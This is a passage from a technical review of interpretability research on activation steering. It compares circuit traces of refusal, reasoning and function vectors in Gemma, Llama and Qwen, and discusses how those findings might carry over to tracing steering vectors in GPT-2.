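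They scored every edge after the injection with the integrated-gradient method and looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced 85% of the change in logit difference:

| Model | Edges after the injection | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The team takes this as strong evidence that refusal steering targets specific subnetworks. A random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison, since it might also need only a tenth of the edges. A tenth can still mean 16,100 edges, which is too many to explain one at a time. In GPT-2 small, the equivalent for a vector added before layer 6 would be only about 760.

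The strongest edges mostly lead into MLP blocks. In each cell below, the first number is the share of all edges with that destination, and the second is the share among the strongest edges (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen):

| Destination | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 46% → 0% | 58% → 6% | 65% → 5% |
| Keys | 23% → 0% | 19% → 2% | 16% → 1% |
| Values | 23% → 16% | 19% → 32% | 16% → 24% |
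| MLP blocks | 7% → 50% | 3% → 53% | 2% → 56% |
| Unembedding | 1% → 34% | 0.3% → 8% | 0.3% → 14% |

Some of the MLP blocks' lead is unsurprising, because an MLP block reads the whole stream while a head reads only a small part of it. The near absence of queries and keys is more informative, since most of the available edges lead into them. They do appear among the weaker edges, though. In the full circuits, 35% of edges for Llama and 37% for Qwen lead into queries.

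### What the freezing tests removed

The team then intervened on each route during generation. The numbers are percentage points lost from the rate at which steering produced the intended behaviour, averaged over steering towards refusal and away from it:

| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all attention patterns | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| Freeze all values | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
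| Remove the steering value vectors | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| Remove the vector from MLP inputs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

The averages are slightly higher as shares of the steering effect, at roughly 10%, 72%, 53% and 51%, because steering changed the rate by 79 to 99 points. By either measure, changes in attention patterns matter little in all three models.

The fair comparison for the MLP test is removing the steering value vectors, and the two averages are almost equal (47 and 45). The heads matter more in Gemma, the MLP blocks matter more in Qwen, and there is no real difference in Llama. The table's result for freezing the values can't be compared fairly with the MLP result, because freezing also blocks what earlier components wrote in response to the vector, whereas the MLP test blocks only the vector itself. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the MLP blocks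 in depth.

The losses don't add up to 100 either, because the routes overlap.

The sign of the coefficient also matters. In Llama, removing the steering value vectors reduced the steering effect by 86 points when the vector induced refusals and by 38 in the opposite direction. In Qwen, the reductions were 17 and 46 points. The underlying rates each come from about 100 prompts, so a gap of a few points could be noise, but these gaps are much larger. A trace of a positive sentiment vector in GPT-2 may therefore be of little use for understanding the same vector with its sign reversed.

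### Different vectors, nearly the same circuit

In Gemma and Llama, the team also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layers, one to make suitable responses more likely and the other on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The cosine similarities between these two vectors, and between each of them and the difference-of-averages vector, were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Their circuits overlapped far more. For any two circuits, the larger one contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's edges, whereas random circuits of these sizes would share less than 15%. Each vector also remained effective when restricted to another vector's circuit. This is good evidence that a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't imply different mechanisms.

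It's less clear what the shared circuit is for. The vectors may overlap because they all concern refusal, and because some of the training text for the two learned ones came from a model steered with the difference of averages. Or perhaps most vectors added at that layer would reach the output through similar edges. Tracing a wedding vector and a sentiment vector from the same layer of GPT-2 would help answer this. If their circuits also overlap by 90%, the shared circuit is a general route to the output and has little to do with either topic.

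Most of a vector's dimensions also seem unnecessary. The team ranked the dimensions by how strongly the outcome depended on them, averaged over increasing coefficients, and set the weakest to zero. Most of the effect survived until they had removed about 85% of the dimensions in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Gemma, removing up to about 40% of the dimensions at random also did little harm. This resembles the result in GPT-2 XL, where the first 70% of the wedding vector's dimensions could work as well as the whole vector.

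However, the refusal vectors disturb ordinary text much more than the wedding vector does. They raised perplexity on general text from 12.84 to 17.63 in Gemma and from 9.45 to 11.45 in Qwen, while the wedding vector left GPT-2 XL's perplexity on unrelated sentences almost unchanged. Some of the MLP activity in the refusal traces could be a response to this broader disturbance.

### Reasoning vectors in the last two layers

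*Small Vectors, Big Effects* covers Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 28 layers, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with 32. The researchers froze all the weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector at one layer, rewarding correct answers to math problems. They added the vector to that layer's output at every position and measured accuracy on six benchmarks.

Qwen's sampled answers scored an average of 14.3% without a vector and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. A vector at the last layer alone raised the average to 29.4%. No head or MLP block runs after that point, so the effect at each position is entirely direct. The vector was most similar to the output direction of the token "To" (cosine similarity 0.37), and it changed probabilities mainly at the first generated token.

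The vector is the same at every position, but it mostly affects the first token because of softmax. If a vector raises the logit of "To" by 2, the probability of "To" rises from 20% to 65% where it is already plausible, but only from 0.01% to 0.07% where it isn't. In a test of this explanation, putting "To" at the end of each prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

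The effect was weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector favoured "Step" and similar tokens, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.12, and closed only a modest part of the gap to full fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, possibly because the vector also affects later tokens that don't need changing.

With the vector one layer earlier, a single block remains. The researchers could therefore isolate each route by choosing where in the block to add it:

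- **After the whole block.** In both models, this worked about as well as a vector trained for the last layer, so part of the effect is direct.
- **After attention but before the MLP block.** This kept over half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, although no head received the vector.
- **At one head's queries, keys or values.** In Qwen, adding the vector to the values of head 1 closed the remaining gap, while adding it to any head's queries or keys did little. In Llama, no single projection or whole head closed it.

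Because the steering vector is present at every position, Qwen's head 1 writes nearly the same addition everywhere. That should be equivalent to adding another fixed vector just before the MLP block. A vector trained at that point reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for the original penultimate-layer vector. In Llama, a vector trained there did as well as the original, so attention either contributes little or contributes through several heads.

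These tests are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that attention patterns matter little when every position has the vector. But they are weaker evidence about a vector added in the middle of a model, where changed attention could affect many later blocks. The researchers found the middle-layer vectors harder to attribute to particular components.

### Early vectors don't become the later ones

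Vectors trained at many different layers of Qwen produced similar gains, but early vectors do not appear to turn into the ones trained at later layers. The researchers compared the shift that an early vector caused at each later layer with the vector trained there, and the two soon became nearly orthogonal.

Orthogonal vectors can still cause the same behaviour, so the researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, each constrained to be orthogonal to the original. Neither performed as well. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

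Yet the results converge in the final stream, where the average shifts from vectors at layers 0 to 26 had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, compared with around 0.21 with the last-layer vector. Different components may therefore produce much the same final change. Comparing the final change $\Delta x$ across injection layers in GPT-2 would help show whether different component lists mean different effects.

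The normalisation at a single layer can also make a large difference. Qwen's vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers traced the lower scores to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. A poor result at one injection layer in GPT-2 could also have a local cause, so tests should include neighbouring layers.

### A successful vector need not recreate a natural activation

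Neither of these studies shows whether steering puts the model in the same state that an ordinary prompt would. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this in the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts contained ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. In a shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers.

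The steering vector, a type called a function vector, is built from the average output of selected heads (three in Qwen, one in Llama) on correct prompts. The researchers added it at the final token of the shuffled prompt, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. For comparison, they also copied in the model's natural activations from the correct prompt. They scored each change by how much it favoured the right answer, with natural activations in all remaining layers counting as 1:

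| Change at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, usual strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, usual strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

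At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So steering worked without recreating the natural activation at that layer. The natural activation alone did almost nothing. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the right one. A trace of the Qwen vector might therefore identify components that respond to many large vectors and have no special role in the task.

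These results cover one favourable task and layer per model. The final token may also not yet have collected the task from the examples by layer 7 or 8. If so, later heads would read the wrong examples again and undo the patch. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural task state could be at other positions or form in later layers.

In another test, they added the vector as usual and subtracted it again at a later layer. If the model had quickly converted the vector into something else, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The result is harder to interpret if the layers in between have already removed part of the vector, because subtracting all of it then leaves a push in the opposite direction.

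In a contrasting case from the same paper, an edit did change a value the model uses. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write down its current state while working through a series of moves. They then changed one internal bit of that state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

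In the first version, blocking one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second, blocking four connections together removed about 69%. So the effect of a single-bit edit can travel mainly through one connection or be spread across several, and a simple steering vector in GPT-2 may not have a simple trace.

### What carries over to GPT-2

GPT-2 differs from these models in several ways that affect a trace:

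| | GPT-2 | Newer models in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean | RMSNorm, which doesn't |
| Position | learned vectors in the stream | rotation of queries and keys |
| Keys and values | separate for each head | shared by groups of heads |
| MLP neurons | one input each | two inputs, multiplied together |
| Training | web text | often instructions or mathematics as well |
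| Steered positions | often only the first few | every position, or the final prompt token |

Which positions are steered probably matters most. Shifting every key by the same amount mostly cancels out in the softmax, but shifting the key at one position doesn't. Freezing attention had little effect in Cheng and colleagues' study, but that doesn't justify leaving queries and keys out of a trace of the wedding vector.

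The result seems more likely to hold when the steering vector is applied at every position in GPT-2, except perhaps in heads that attend mostly to the first token.

The normalisation formula probably matters less. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, but for a random vector in GPT-2 small this removes on average only 1/768 of its squared length. Gemma 2 also normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so each head's contribution depends on the other heads' outputs. Head contributions are therefore easier to separate in GPT-2, which lacks this step.

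In Llama 3.2 3B, each group of three heads shares keys and values, so a single edge into a value feeds three heads, compared with one in GPT-2. "A tenth of the edges" therefore describes a different level of detail in each model.

The MLP results are the hardest to transfer. A neuron in the newer models multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$m(x) = \sum_j g(k_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

Steering can change either factor, and changing the sign of $w_j\cdot x$ reverses what the neuron writes. Suppose the first factor is 0.84 and the second is 0.5, so the neuron writes 0.42 times its value vector. If steering lowers the second factor to −0.5, the neuron writes −0.42 times its value vector. A GPT-2 neuron can't write −0.42 times its value vector, because GELU never goes below −0.17. It seems plausible that MLP blocks also carry much of a steering effect in GPT-2, but we can't tell from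 the newer models which neurons would do so or how.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could also make a trace misleading. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) points out that the layers therefore have to write enough to outweigh the current word's own embedding when they predict the next word. A vector recorded on " weddings" may still contain some of that embedding, which directly favours repeating " weddings". If the experimenter steers every position, later layers might suppress this part as they would for any current word. The experimenter could then mistake GPT-2's usual way of avoiding repetition for resistance to steering.

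Instruction training also limits the comparison. A refusal usually begins with one of a few standard phrases, and Cheng and colleagues found that their trained vectors worked much better when training covered only the first 64 tokens of each response. A topic such as weddings can affect any part of a text through many different words, so its effect may be more spread out across both positions and components.

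Shih and colleagues' result about size doesn't transfer directly either. The wedding vector at a coefficient of 1 is as long as the natural difference between " weddings" and a space, but "Anger" minus "Calm" at a coefficient of 10 is ten times its natural length, so it is more likely to work in an unnatural way.

Their subtraction test would be especially useful for the wedding vector. One could add the vector at position 1 before layer 6 of GPT-2 XL and subtract it from the same position before a later layer $L$. Heads from layer $L$ onwards could then no longer read the vector itself, but they could still read what earlier components wrote in response to it. Repeating this for every $L$ would show by which layer later positions have received most of the information needed for steering.

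### The direct evidence in GPT-2

Nobody appears to have published a head-by-head trace of a steering vector in GPT-2, and a further search for this comparison didn't find one. The existing studies each cover part of the problem:

| Study | Steering vector | Analysis of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | topics and emotions, GPT-2 XL | none |
| Conmy and Nanda | anger and weddings, GPT-2 XL | none, only features at the injection layer |
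| Lee and colleagues | toxicity, last layer of GPT-2 medium | none |
| Tigges and colleagues | sentiment, GPT-2 small | nine heads, in unsteered runs |
| Makelov and colleagues | names, inside the heads of GPT-2 small | edits to heads in a known circuit |

The work by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to a full trace for a vector in the residual stream, but it doesn't trace the circuit with the vector present, which is the only missing part.

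*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) follows signals between attention heads in GPT-2 small on ordinary prompts. The method starts from a head that attends strongly to some token, splits the attention score into contributions from earlier heads, keeps the few large ones and repeats the process from those heads. On 256 Mary-and-John prompts, it needed only one pass over the data and no corrupted sentences. It also found redundant paths, with dense connections among heads in layers 7 to 9.

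The set of heads from the method's most frequent connections had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the known circuit. If that circuit has 26 heads, the method found about 18 of them and about 17 others. Some of the others may be real members that Wang and colleagues missed, but two reasonable methods can still produce quite different lists, even for GPT-2's best-known behaviour.

This method could show which heads in a steered run attend to different positions because of the vector. It would miss heads that only copy the vector through their values, a route that mattered more in the refusal traces. It would therefore work better for a vector added at a single position than for one added at every position.

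*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also catalogues heads in GPT-2 small, assigning possible roles to each based on the sparse-autoencoder features most associated with it. For example, it identifies heads 0.5 and 3.0 as detecting repeated tokens, based on nine of the top ten features for head 0.5 and eight of the top ten for head 3.0.

The catalogue matches Wang and colleagues' findings on head 3.0 but not on head 0.1. In the catalogue, the top six features of head 0.1 are all variants of the word "of", whereas Wang and colleagues found that the head detects a repeated name. The head may well do both. If a steering vector changes the output of a head like this, neither label is enough to determine what the change does, so the experimenter has to decode the change and patch it.
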